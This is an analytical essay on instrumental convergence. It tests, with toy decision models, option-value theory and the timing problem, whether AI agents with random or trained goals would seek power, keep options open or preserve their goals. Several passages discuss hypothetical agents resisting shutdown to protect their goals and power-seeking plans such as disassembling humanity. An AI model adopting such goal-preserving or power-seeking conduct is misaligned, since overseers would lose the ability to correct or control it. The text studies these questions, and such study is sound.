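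Nobody knows exactly which goals training will produce, so we still need probabilities to represent our ignorance, but they needn't treat all outcomes alike. Gallow describes as fair the concern that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to have any of the countless other possible desires. He sets it aside because he wants to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. But Bostrom's argument doesn't clearly require random goals, because the orthogonality thesis limits what we can infer from an agent's intelligence, not from its training.

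The objection is therefore strong against using random agents to forecast how a particular system will behave. But it doesn't show that trained systems are less likely than random agents to seek resources or control. They could be more likely to do so if training mostly produced open-ended goals. The share of trained systems that favour a step may also vary with the training method, since different methods may produce different goals.

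### Goals about outcomes, histories and actions

We also have to decide what goals can be about. In the running example, the agent cares only about where it ends up. But agents can also care about how they get there, or about what they themselves do. For example, someone might want to win an election only if they can do it without lying.

Gallow distinguishes two ways to set up a decision. In a "small world" decision, the description of at least one possible result leaves out which act the agent chose, so two acts could lead to the same result. In a "grand world" decision, every result includes the act or its near-term consequences, so no two acts can lead to the same result.

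Gallow shows why this matters by describing an agent that has one act guaranteed to bring about each possible result, and a further act that could lead to any of them. In the small-world version, no desires make the uncertain act better than all the others, since the agent can pick the act that guarantees its favourite result. In the grand-world version, the agent may enjoy not knowing what will happen, so it could prefer the uncertain act. More generally, Gallow proves that for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many desires make that act the single best choice. One such desire gives the same value to every result that includes the act and a lower value to all the rest.

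Comparing the running example with the variation shows the effect on probabilities. In the variation, going left gives an equal chance of A, B, C or D, and going right lets the agent choose any of the four. The figures below assume that the agent's utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| What the agent cares about | A, or a free choice of B, C or D | An equal chance of A, B, C or D, or a free choice of them |
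|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes only | 3/4 | 1 |
| Whole histories | 3/4 | about 0.905 |
| The first move only | 1/2 | 1/2 |

*Probability that the agent goes right*

In the running example, each outcome can be reached by only one route, so counting histories changes nothing. In the variation, each outcome can be reached by two routes, which makes eight histories. The agent now goes left if the average value of the four histories on the left is higher than the value of the best history on the right. This happens about 9.5 per cent of the time, so going right is no longer absolutely convergent.

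Gallow prefers grand-world decisions because real agents face them. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to take apart humanity for raw materials. He is right to allow for such preferences, but giving each history an independent value repeats the problem with the towels. Reaching A by going left is very similar to reaching A by going right, and the more similarly agents value the two routes to each outcome, the closer the 0.905 gets to 1.

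Goals that assign a reward to each state at each moment are a much narrower class than goals about whole histories. The delivery robot gets a reward for every parcel, so it can use a full battery for one delivery after another. A goal about histories might give value to a delivery on Tuesday only if the robot stood still on Monday. If we count all such goals equally, we include many that reward the robot for not preparing. So a result about most reward functions may not hold for most goals about histories.

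Tarsney considers agents that also have preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power even when this would otherwise maximise their expected utility. He thinks we could not then claim that anything is absolutely convergent, since an agent could have an arbitrarily strong aversion to any kind of action. He is less sure that such preferences would affect weak or strict convergence, since he thinks an ignorant observer should consider attraction and aversion equally likely. He leaves a full treatment to another paper.

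A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that going right counts as seeking power, and that one agent in five refuses to do it whatever the outcome, one in five insists on it, and the rest care only about outcomes. In the running example, the probability of going right is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65, still more than half. In the variation with the equal chance, it is 0.8 instead of 1. These figures assume that attraction and aversion to seeking power are equally common. An observer who knew that developers had trained an agent to dislike seeking power would no longer have reason to assume this.

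## Why the claim concerns first steps and not whole plans

To measure how often random goals favour an option, we also have to say what counts as an option. It could be a single act with fixed consequences, a complete contingency plan, or only the first step of a plan. Gallow proves results about single acts, extends them to plans, and concludes that most of the goals on Bostrom's list are not convergent. A critic who read a draft of his paper thought he was asking about the wrong kind of option.

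### Random goals in one-off choices

In a one-off choice, the agent acts once and makes no further decisions. Gallow's first two results show only that infinitely many desires favour one act over another or, in a grand-world decision, over all its rivals. To construct desires that favour one act over another, we choose a set of outcomes that the first act makes more probable than the second does, then value everything in the set at 1 and everything else at 0. Any two numbers work if the first is higher, so there are infinitely many such desires.

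This doesn't establish how probable such desires are, but his third result does. Under his sampling conditions, a random agent is as likely to prefer the first of two acts as the second.

The idea behind Gallow's proof is that every utility function has a mirror image, in which an outcome that was 0.2 above the mean is 0.2 below it, and likewise for every other outcome. The two functions are equally probable, because each outcome's utility is distributed symmetrically about the mean and independently of the others. Expected utility is a weighted average, so if one act is better than another by some amount, it is worse by the same amount in the mirror image. Each utility function that favours the first act can therefore be paired with an equally probable one that favours the second.

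For example, suppose the mean is 0.5 and an agent values A at 0.9, B at 0.6 and C at 0.4. It prefers A to a coin toss between B and C, by 0.9 to 0.5. Its mirror image values A at 0.1, B at 0.4 and C at 0.6, and prefers the coin toss by 0.5 to 0.1. This holds whatever the acts are, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is watering a plant.

No act in a one-off choice, therefore, has a probability above 1/2 of being best. To be best, an act has to beat every rival, and it beats any particular rival only half the time.

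Gallow's fifth result is that in a grand-world decision with $n$ acts, each act has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$ of being best. This lower limit is 25 per cent for three acts, 12.5 per cent for four and about one in half a million for 20. The limit holds because an act beats each of its $n-1$ rivals half the time, and beating some of them makes it more likely to beat the rest. An act comes close to the limit when its value is almost sure to be average and its rivals' values vary widely, since it is then best only if every rival turns out below average.

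### The preference for predictable acts

The fourth result explains why some acts are best more often than others. It concerns how much an act leaves to chance, which Gallow measures by the length of its list of probabilities, treated as a vector:

$$\lVert P\rVert = \sqrt{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots}$$

An act whose outcome is certain has length 1. An act with four equally likely outcomes has length $\sqrt{4 \times (1/4)^2} = 0.5$. If the utilities of outcomes are independent and follow the same normal distribution, then longer acts are more likely to be best in a grand-world decision.

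This happens because the expected utility of an act with several possible outcomes is an average of their utilities, and averages vary less than single values. An act with only one possible outcome is therefore more likely to be very good or very bad for the agent.

Suppose that the first of three acts has a certain outcome and each of the others has four equally likely outcomes, with no outcome in common. Their lengths are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The first act is best if it beats both rivals. The correlation between its two margins of victory is $1/(1 + 0.5^2) = 0.8$, and a standard formula for normal variables gives

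$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin 0.8}{2\pi} \approx 0.398.$$

So the first act has about a 39.8 per cent chance of being best, and each of the others has about a 30.1 per cent chance. The first act also has a 39.8 per cent chance of being worst.

This effect depends on how finely we divide outcomes. Suppose an agent can go to the beach, the cinema or the museum, each with a single certain outcome and a 1/3 probability of being best. Then suppose the museum's cloakroom gives each visitor one of four numbered tags at random. If we count the four tags as separate outcomes with independent utilities, the museum's length falls to 0.5 and its chance of being best falls to about 28 per cent, although few agents would avoid a museum because of its cloakroom tags.

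Gallow sees no general connection between predictability and Bostrom's list. An agent that enhances its own cognition may not know what it will choose afterwards, so the enhancement could leave more to chance. A very disruptive agent could also leave more to chance by protecting its life than by ending it. Eliminating humanity might make the world more predictable, but the plan to do so could depend on how people reacted.

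### The dispute over Gallow's draft

The critic objected that none of these choices included anything like acquiring resources or improving technology. Those goals are supposed to put an agent in a better position to pursue its ends later, and a one-off choice has no later choice to prepare for.

Gallow replied that he had started with the easy cases and then extended the results to sequences of choices. A "resolute" agent chooses a whole contingency plan at the start and sticks to it, so it in effect makes one choice among plans. Given any two plans, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. He argued that when an early step leads to more choices, more plans begin with that step, so the agent is more likely to choose one of them. But these power-seeking plans also tend to leave more to chance, which makes the agent less likely to choose them. He didn't know which effect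 would be stronger in a more realistic example that the critic had sketched.

The critic then accepted the result about plans but said it answered a different question. One plan might consist of a million small changes to the world. Another might begin by improving technology and continue with 999,999 larger changes. Random desires could favour these two plans equally often even if, for almost all desires, the best plan began by improving technology. The critic suggested asking how likely the agent is to choose each *initial* action.

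The running example shows that both of them are right about their own question. The agent has four plans, apart from random mixtures of them:

| Plan | First step | Probability that the plan is best |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A | left | 1/4 |
| Go right, then choose B | right | 1/4 |
| Go right, then choose C | right | 1/4 |
| Go right, then choose D | right | 1/4 |

As Gallow says, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. But three of the four plans begin by going right, so going right is the best first step with probability 3/4. A group of plans can contain the best one with probability well above 1/2, even though no single plan can be best with probability above 1/2.

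Only the result about first steps bears on convergence. The claim is that some present actions leave an agent better placed whatever it does later, and agents that want B, C and D do different things later. Arbital also states the claim in terms of first steps. It divides an agent's possible strategies into two classes, and the question is whether, for most goals, the best strategy lies in the same class. In its example, the agent's opening move is a choice between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more.

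Arbital suggests calling a class of strategies convergent if it contains the best strategy for at least 90 per cent of utility functions. The running example would meet this threshold only if going right led to at least nine outcomes, with only A on the left.

To compare two first steps, we have to compare the best plan that begins with each. A step that is better than doing nothing can still be worse than another step. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but you shouldn't buy it if someone else is selling one for $400.

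We can group plans in other ways, and a large enough group will usually contain the best plan. For example, "every plan except going right and choosing C" contains it with probability 3/4. We learn little from this about what the agent will do now, since the group includes plans that begin with either step. Grouping plans by their first step is more useful because the agent has to take that step before making its later choices, and an observer can see it happen.

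Gallow recognises this effect in an example where, each day, an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. He says the agent is very likely to wait on the first day, because only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting. If there are ten prizes and the agent cares only about which one it gets, it waits on the first day with probability 9/10. It waits all the way to the tenth prize with probability only 1/10, so being very likely to keep its options open on the first day doesn't make it likely to keep them open throughout.

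### How far Gallow's objection still applies

Leaving more to chance can weaken the tendency to go right. Suppose we replace B, C and D with three lotteries, each with four equally likely outcomes, and that no outcome appears twice. If utilities are independent and normally distributed, the probability of going right falls from 75 to about 65 per cent. It can't fall below 50 per cent in this example, because each lottery alone has a 50 per cent chance of beating A.

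The chance of going right can fall further if there is more than one option on the left. Suppose the left offers a choice between two certain outcomes, and the right offers a choice among three lotteries, each spread evenly over a huge number of outcomes. All three lotteries will have close to average value, so the agent goes right only when both outcomes on the left are below average, which happens about a quarter of the time. The best plan is usually on the left, even though more plans begin on the right. Gallow is therefore right that we can't settle the matter just by counting plans.

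His final conclusion is also compatible with the critic's. He says that, for most items on Bostrom's list, a random agent is no more likely than not to pursue them in some decisions. The critic says that in some environments almost all random agents would improve their technology first. We therefore need to know which kinds of decision agents actually face.

According to Thorstad, Gallow shows that his own constraints on desires severely limit the number of convergent goals, and that we can't predict problematic power-seeking without more substantive assumptions about the agents. But the running example satisfies the same constraints, and one first step is still three times as likely as the other. The substantive assumption in the example is about the agent's situation, namely that going right leads to three outcomes and going left to one. We stipulated this, but to apply the result to a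 real agent, we would have to defend a similar claim about its options.

### Improving technology first

The critic's last example was meant to remove both influences Gallow described. The state of the world is a list of numbers, and the agent knows exactly what each action will do, so chance plays no part. A small edit changes one number by 0.01. If the agent improves its technology, it can change a number by 0.1 instead. It still has the same number of actions at each later step, but each has a larger effect.

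In a smaller version of the example, the world is a single number that starts at 0. In the first period, the agent either improves its technology or does nothing. In each of the next nine periods, it can raise the number, lower it or leave it alone. Without the improvement, the agent can finish at any multiple of 0.01 from −0.09 to 0.09. With the improvement, it can finish at any multiple of 0.1 from −0.9 to 0.9. Either way, there are 19 possible final numbers.

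Suppose the agent wants to finish as close as possible to some target, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Improving technology is the better first step for about 90 per cent of targets. Doing nothing is better for about 9 per cent, all of them close to zero, where small edits allow more precision. The remaining targets are so close to zero that the agent would finish there either way.

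Suppose instead that we can't predict the utility of a final number from the utilities of the numbers near it, as Gallow's independence condition requires. If all these utilities come from the same distribution, the agent is equally likely to choose either first step. Each step gives access to 19 final numbers, with only 0 in common, so neither is more likely to give access to the agent's favourite. Tarsney's swapping condition leads to the same answer.

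So in this version, the case for convergence depends entirely on agents valuing similar outcomes similarly, which we can't assume under either philosopher's conditions. The critic had earlier suggested a distribution such as a Gaussian process, and admitted that the result depended a little on which one was chosen.

The example also assumes that better technology takes away the small edits. Most real improvements let us do larger things without preventing us from doing smaller ones. If small edits were still possible, an agent that cared only about the final number would never lose by improving first, because it could always do what it would have done without the improvement.

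### Does it matter if the agent sticks to its plan?

Gallow's answer to the critic assumed a resolute agent, which keeps to the plan it chose at the start even if the plan stops maximising expected utility. The orthodox alternative is a sophisticated agent, which predicts its later choices and takes them into account when choosing its first step. If it can bind its future self, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, it can behave just like a resolute agent.

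Gallow illustrates the difference with an agent that wants only paperclips. A perfectly reliable predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if and only if the agent will hand over one paperclip at the second stage. At the first stage, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid being told the prediction. Gallow assumes that the agent follows evidential decision theory, so it chooses the option it would be most glad to learn it had chosen.

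If the agent doesn't know the prediction, it would be glad to learn that it hands over the single paperclip, since this would show that it had received the 100. Once it knows the prediction, handing over the paperclip only leaves it with one fewer. A resolute agent refuses to give up the 90, hears the prediction, hands over one paperclip as planned and ends up with 99. A sophisticated agent realises that it would not hand over the paperclip if it knew the prediction, so it gives up 90 to avoid learning it, hands over one more and ends up with 9.

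The critic thought that this puzzle had nothing to do with convergence, and it makes no difference to the running example. An agent whose favourite outcome is C goes right and then chooses C, whether it commits to that plan at the start or predicts its later choice. The same is true of ordinary decisions involving chance, because the expected utility of a plan is a weighted average of its value on each branch that might occur. If part of the plan were not best on some branch, the agent could improve the whole plan by changing that part. So the best plan at the start remains the best one later.

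Tarsney's random agents have goals that don't change, and they choose without regard to their past choices or the rest of the tree. His model excludes cases like the paperclip puzzle, in which a choice is also evidence of what a predictor has already done.

Gallow argues that a resolute agent would tend to wait for a later prize because most plans begin by waiting. A sophisticated agent would also tend to wait, because it takes the first prize only if that prize is better than the best of the others. He sees no reason to expect the tendency to be equally strong in both agents. In the version with ten prizes, however, both wait with probability 9/10, because each waits unless the first prize is its favourite.

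### Russian roulette

A tendency to keep options open can differ from a tendency to stay alive, even though a dead agent makes no more choices. In Gallow's example, an agent can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1/6 chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again.

Suppose there are at most three rounds. The agent can plan to stop immediately, or to play one, two or three rounds if it lives that long. Three of these four plans begin with roulette. Gallow asks us to imagine a resolute agent that is equally likely to choose any plan. With this limit, it would play the first round with probability 3/4. Its chance of survival would be only about 78 per cent, even though stopping immediately would guarantee survival.

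How likely a random agent is to play depends on what it cares about. The possible histories are stopping immediately, dying in one of the three rounds, and surviving one, two or three rounds before the game ends. If these seven histories have independent, normally distributed utilities, the agent plays the first round with a probability of about 70 per cent. This is less than 3/4 because plans with more rounds leave more to chance. If the agent cares only whether it ends up alive or dead, and is equally likely to prefer either, the probability is 1/2, because it plays only if it prefers to be dead.

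Gallow says that a sophisticated agent would also tend to play, though less strongly than a resolute one. If both evaluate the same seven histories and their goals don't change, they make the same choice.

He concludes that a bias towards steps that *allow* more choices is different from a bias towards steps that *guarantee* more choices, and that an agent with either bias need not be biased towards survival. The example shows that having more options is not the same as surviving. But it also makes survival less useful than usual, because an agent that takes the safe option has nothing left to decide.

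Suppose we change the game so that the safe option leads to a free choice among B, C and D, and roulette leads to the same choice if the agent survives the single round. An agent that cares only about its final outcome now plays roulette only if it prefers death to each of B, C and D. If death and the other three outcomes are equally likely to be its favourite, this happens with probability 1/4. Otherwise, the agent takes the safe option, because it needs to be alive to get what it wants.

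## Option value, and whose later goals the options serve

Since at least the 1970s, economists have studied option value, the extra value a position has because of the choices it leaves open. In the classic models, the chooser is uncertain about something, such as the future value of the options or their own future preferences. The agent in the running example is certain about both, so the economists' results don't automatically apply to it.

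### Choices that nobody can undo

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and, separately, Claude Henry published work on when to make an irreversible choice. The standard example is a tract of wild land that its owner can develop now, later or never.

Suppose planners can drain a marsh for farmland now, or wait ten years and then decide. Draining it now earns £1 million over those ten years, and leaving it alone earns nothing. After that, the farmland is worth £6 million. The undrained marsh would be worth either £10 million or nothing, with equal probability, and the planners will find out which before the later decision.

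If the planners replace the marsh's uncertain value with its average of 5, they will drain it now, because this gives them 1 + 6 = 7, while waiting and then draining gives only 6. But planners who wait can keep the marsh if it proves to be worth 10 and drain it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. People who calculate with averages choose the irreversible act too often, a mistake Henry called the "irreversibility effect".

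The amount that the planners overlooked is called the quasi-option value. If $b$ is the later value of the marsh and $d$ the later value of the farmland, it is

$$E[\max(b,d)] - \max(E[b],E[d]),$$

where $E$ stands for the average over what the planners might learn. In the example, it is 8 − 6 = 2. It can't be negative, because free information never takes away a plan. Arrow and Fisher treat it as a deduction from the benefits of development. Subtracting 2 from the 7 that draining seemed to offer leaves 5, which is less than the 6 that waiting seemed to offer. The planners don't have to dislike risk for this to work.

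According to the OECD, the correction requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The example shows why. If the planners already knew that the marsh was worth 5, or would learn its value only after the later decision, they should drain it now. If they could restore the marsh free of charge, draining it now would be worth 1 + 8 = 9, because they could farm it for ten years and still change their minds.

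*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann 1989) shows that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the example, the chance to learn raises the value of the best choice from 7 to 8, so the information is worth 1, but the quasi-option value of waiting is 2. If draining earned 3 in the first ten years instead of 1, the planners should drain the marsh at once and the information would be worth nothing, but the quasi-option value would still be 2. Hanemann adds that some of his conclusions need modifying when the planners can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) notes a related result in the theory of investment, where Dixit and Pindyck also found a positive option value under uncertainty and irreversibility.

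Planners who wait can still drain the marsh later, but in the running example an agent that goes right can never have A. Unlike the planners, the agent also has nothing to learn. When $b$ and $d$ are known, the two terms of the formula are equal and the quasi-option value is zero.

### Not knowing what you will want

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. Economists call such a set a menu. Ahn and Sarver (2021) give the example of someone who doesn't know whether she will prefer salad or steak for dinner, and so may want to keep both available.

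Kreps assumes a finite set of options and a complete, consistent ranking of the menus that can be made from them. He adds two conditions:

- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. This is the preference for flexibility.
- If adding some options to a menu makes it no better, adding them still makes no difference after the menu has gained other options. For example, if soup adds nothing to a menu of salad, it adds nothing to a menu of salad and steak.

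He proves that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when we can represent the value of a menu $M$ as

$$V(M) = \sum_{s \in S} \max_{z \in M} U(z,s).$$

Each $s$ is a possible later taste, and $U(z,s)$ is the value of option $z$ to someone with that taste, including any weight for how likely the taste is. The person behaves as if she expects to learn her taste before choosing from the menu, and values the menu by adding up the value of its best option under each taste.

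Suppose our diner is equally likely to want a light meal or a heavy one when she orders. If she wants a light meal, salad is worth 8 to her and steak 4. If she wants a heavy one, salad is worth 3 and steak 9. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 5.5 to her on average, one that serves only steak is worth 6.5, and one that serves both is worth 8.5. So she can prefer the combined menu to either single-dish menu. Someone who already knew her taste would value the combined menu exactly as highly as the better single-dish menu.

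We can't infer from the formula how likely the diner thinks each taste is because, as Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, representations of this kind can't separate tastes from beliefs. A meal worth 8 with probability 0.5 contributes 4 to the total, and so does a meal worth 16 with probability 0.25. Ahn and Sarver solve this problem by considering both which menu a person chooses and what she later chooses from it. Together, these choices identify the probabilities and the utilities if she correctly anticipates her later choices. Ahn and Sarver also characterise the case in which she completely overlooks a taste that she may turn out to have.

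Preference for flexibility is an assumption about the person, and many people violate it. Someone trying to give up smoking may prefer a house without cigarettes to the same house with cigarettes in a drawer. Kreps's diner, by contrast, trusts her later self to choose well, because she judges each meal by the taste she will have when she eats it.

### Ranking menus by counting

We could also try to rank menus without mentioning anybody's tastes. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ask how much freedom a menu gives the person choosing from it, and propose three axioms:

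- **Indifference between no-choice situations.** All menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- **Strict monotonicity.** A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

If the ranking is also transitive, meaning that if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z, these axioms imply that one menu offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more options. In the running example, {B, C} offers more freedom than {B}, so by independence {B, C, D} offers more than {B, D}. {B, D} offers more than {B}, which offers the same as {A}. So, by transitivity, going right leads to more freedom than going left.

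Pattanaik and Xu call this counting rule "naive", and their framework contains no information about how similar the options are. Under their axioms, a menu containing only the beach with a red towel offers as much freedom as one containing only the museum. If we add the beach with a blue towel to both menus, independence requires them to remain equal. So a choice between two towels at the beach offers as much freedom as a choice between the beach and the museum. Anyone who finds this absurd has to reject one of the axioms, most obviously independence.

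These rankings also leave out some things that people mean by freedom. Ryan (2012) notes in *Freedom* that they take the set of possible options as given and ignore "negative freedoms", roughly the absence of interference by other people. More freedom in this sense also does not make a menu more valuable to any particular person. For example, a menu containing only a prison sentence offers as much freedom as one containing only a holiday.

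Counting options is still useful to an observer who treats all outcomes alike, as in the running example, where the probability is 3/4. But the count then describes what the observer can predict. The agent doesn't have to value freedom or even notice that one menu is longer.

### The agent's ignorance and the observer's

Kreps's formula looks very like the one an observer would use to calculate how valuable a menu is to a random agent. Suppose the utilities of A, B, C and D are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average utility of A is 1/2, and the average of the highest of three such utilities is 3/4. So the average value of having the menu {B, C, D} is

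$$E[\max(u(B),u(C),u(D))] = \frac{3}{4}.$$

The meaning of 3/4 depends on who doesn't know the agent's later tastes. If the agent itself doesn't know them, 3/4 is what the menu is worth to it now. If only the observer doesn't know them, 3/4 is an average over many possible agents, and the menu may not be worth 3/4 to any of them.

To see the difference, suppose going right carries a probability $p$ of failure, which is worth 0, and going left is safe. An agent that is ignorant of its later tastes, but will discover them before the second choice, goes right if

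$$(1-p) \times \frac{3}{4} > \frac{1}{2}.$$

So it accepts any risk of failure below 1/3. An agent that knows it values A at 0.6 and its best outcome on the right at 0.8 goes right if $(1-p) \times 0.8 > 0.6$, so it accepts only risks below 1/4. An agent that values A at 0.9 and nothing on the right above 0.8 wouldn't go right even if doing so were perfectly safe.

| Risk of failure on the right | Agent ignorant of its later tastes | Random agent that knows its tastes |
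|---|---|---|
| 0 | always goes right | goes right with probability 0.75 |
| 0.2 | always goes right | goes right with probability 0.60 |
| 0.4 | always goes left | goes right with probability 0.45 |

With these utilities, the random agent goes right with probability $0.75(1-p)$. This falls to 1/2 at a risk of 1/3, which is also where the ignorant agent switches from right to left. The match depends on the uniform distribution. Suppose instead that each outcome independently has a 10 per cent chance of utility 1 and otherwise has utility 0. An agent ignorant of its later tastes would accept a risk of up to about 63 per cent to go right. But at a risk of 50 per cent, only about 24 per cent of agents that know their tastes strictly prefer to go right, while 10 per cent strictly prefer to go left and the rest are indifferent.

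The two kinds of agent also behave differently after they have gone right. Suppose someone offers the agent a small reward to close off B and D before it chooses. An agent that knows C is its favourite should accept, because it was never going to choose B or D. For the ignorant agent, closing them off would lower the average value of its menu from 3/4 to 1/2, so it should refuse any reward worth less than 1/4. Only the ignorant agent has a reason to keep its options open as such, since the other agent went right because its best outcome was there.

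An agent can also know exactly what it wants without knowing how to get it. Suppose an agent wants only a certain book, which is equally likely to be at A, B, C or D, and will find out where it is after the first move. Going right gives it a 3/4 chance of reaching the book and going left gives it 1/4, so it should go right even if doing so carries a risk of failure of up to 2/3. If it wouldn't find out until after the second choice, going right would be no better than going left, and it should accept no added risk to go right.

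This case is much closer to Arrow and Fisher's marsh than to the original running example, and probably closer to the situation of most real agents. An agent whose goal never changes can still be unsure about the world, and then its options have genuine option value. But we have to show that the agent expects to learn something useful before it must choose, and we can't infer that from our own ignorance of its goals.

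### Better placed for which goals?

Saying that a step leaves an agent "better placed to pursue its goals later" could mean that the agent will be able to do more for the goals it has now, or for whatever goals it has at that later time. The two senses differ only if the agent's goals change, in which case the same options can be very valuable in one sense and useless in the other.

Suppose an agent values A at 0.6, B at 0.8, C at 0.3 and D at 0.1. Normally it would go right and choose B. But suppose going right also replaces its goals with new ones, which are equally likely to make it choose B, C or D. By its present goals, going right is now worth only 0.4 on average, so it should go left and get A, unless it can bind itself to its original plan.

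If this happens to every agent that goes right, having three options on the right no longer helps, because the later choice is as good as random relative to the agent's present goals. With utilities independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of going right falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The convergence argument therefore depends on the agent still having its present goals, or similar enough ones, when it chooses among the options.

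The new goals needn't be identical to the old ones. An agent whose favourite is B only needs its later self to prefer B to C and D, and a randomly chosen replacement goal has a one in three chance of meeting that condition. In an online discussion of goal preservation, a commenter describes an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. It could safely drop the restriction on killing if there were no way to make more paperclips by killing people.

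Kreps's agent, by contrast, values the menu by the tastes it will have later, so it would still go right, whatever those tastes turned out to be. This makes sense for dinner, because most people don't see a change of appetite beforehand as a threat to what they want. They would be more worried about a drug that made them stop caring about their children.

### Gallow's bias towards keeping one's desires

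Bostrom's argument for goal preservation, which *Institutional AI* (2026) restates, is that keeping its *present* final goals normally helps an agent achieve them.

Gallow tests this with a random agent. The agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will make it choose $a$. If it cares only about the prize, it never has a reason to change its desires. There is a 50 per cent chance that it prefers $b$, in which case it strictly prefers to keep them. Otherwise it prefers $a$, which it will get either way, so it is indifferent.

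The agent may also care whether its desires change. Three histories are then possible: keeping its desires and getting $a$, keeping them and getting $b$, or changing them and getting $a$. The agent compares the third with the better of the first two, and Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. If each history is equally likely to be its favourite, the probability that it keeps them is 2/3.

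This is the same effect as in the running example, because keeping its desires leaves the agent two options to choose between by its present standards, while changing them leaves only one. The effect is slightly stronger if the agent can't predict its new desires. Suppose they are equally likely to make it choose $a$ or $b$, and that the four possible histories have independent utilities, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent then keeps its desires about 71 per cent of the time.

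Gallow regards goal preservation as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but gives a counterexample. An agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and its only goal is to push the left one as many times as possible. Pushing the left button changes its goal to pushing the right one as many times as possible, and pushing the right button gives it the goal of pushing the left one.

If the agent always pushes the button it currently wants to push, it will alternate, pushing the left button five times in ten rounds. An agent determined to keep its goal could never push the left button, so changing the goal is the best way to achieve it here. The example is artificial, but it shows that preserving a goal is useful only to the extent that the agent can act on it afterwards.

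Gallow therefore claims a bias in many decisions, but not all. An agent that wants to keep its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change them. But Gallow warns that this bias doesn't tell us that the agent is likely to eliminate everyone who could change its desires, because people might also help satisfy them.

### The timing problem

Gallow asks what the agent's present desires favour. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether an agent has to evaluate its future by its present desires. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

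They distinguish, in the paper's abstract, between means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Defenders of instrumental convergence rely on means-rationality alone, since they want the thesis to cover agents with any final goal. The argument is that an agent can abandon a goal without ever violating means-rationality:

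1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. While the agent still has the goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it.
3. After abandoning the goal, the agent is no longer required to take the means to it.
4. So there is no time at which abandoning the goal makes the agent means-irrational.

In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night, she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines when a friend offers her cake. She hasn't failed at a goal she has on Tuesday, because she no longer wants to eat every cake she is offered.

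Southan claims only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational. He doesn't deny that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, or that keeping it is usually rational.

The natural objection is that Ronya made her mistake on Monday, when she still had the goal and knowingly arranged not to fulfil it. Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to arrange to lack the means one will need later. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal when it fails to achieve it.

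In the online discussion of the paper, a critic replied with a simplified version of another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. The critic argues that if she decides not to press the button, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and can see that she won't get one without pressing it. In the critic's view, means-irrationality is the failure to take a necessary means, not the later failure to achieve the goal.

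The critic's reply is convincing if Marian wants a blue wall. If she threw away her paint on the first day, we would call that irrational, even though she wouldn't fail to finish the wall until the second day. Giving up the goal also leaves the wall unfinished. The exception for goals makes sense only if Marian wants something different, such as never to fail at a goal while she has it.

Another participant in the discussion states this disagreement with two formulas. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and $V_t$ the agent's way of valuing states at that time. The agent could try to maximise the expected value of either of these totals:

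$$\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

Under the left-hand total, the agent judges the whole future by the values it has at the start, $t_0$, so Ronya counts Tuesday's refusal as a failure and has reason to keep her goal. Under the right-hand total, she judges each day by the values she will have that day, so she does not count the refusal as a failure.

The participant objects that an agent maximising the total on the right would want to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy. In the running example, it could make itself love A, go left and be perfectly content without the options on the right. Such agents wouldn't preserve their goals and, if they could change them easily enough, would have little reason to seek resources or anything else on Bostrom's list.

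Southan says that the argument doesn't assume either total. He suggests that an agent could use its present goal to evaluate the future and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal when the failure happens. Abandoning a goal would leave nothing unsatisfied, even if it satisfied nothing.

But this works only for an agent that wants to avoid failures and attaches no value to success. If Marian gives a finished blue wall a value of 1 and everything else 0, she loses 1 by not pressing the button, whether or not we count the unfinished wall as a failure. An expected-utility maximiser with a utility function over outcomes likewise ranks a world with a blue wall above a world without one, regardless of who will want a blue wall later.

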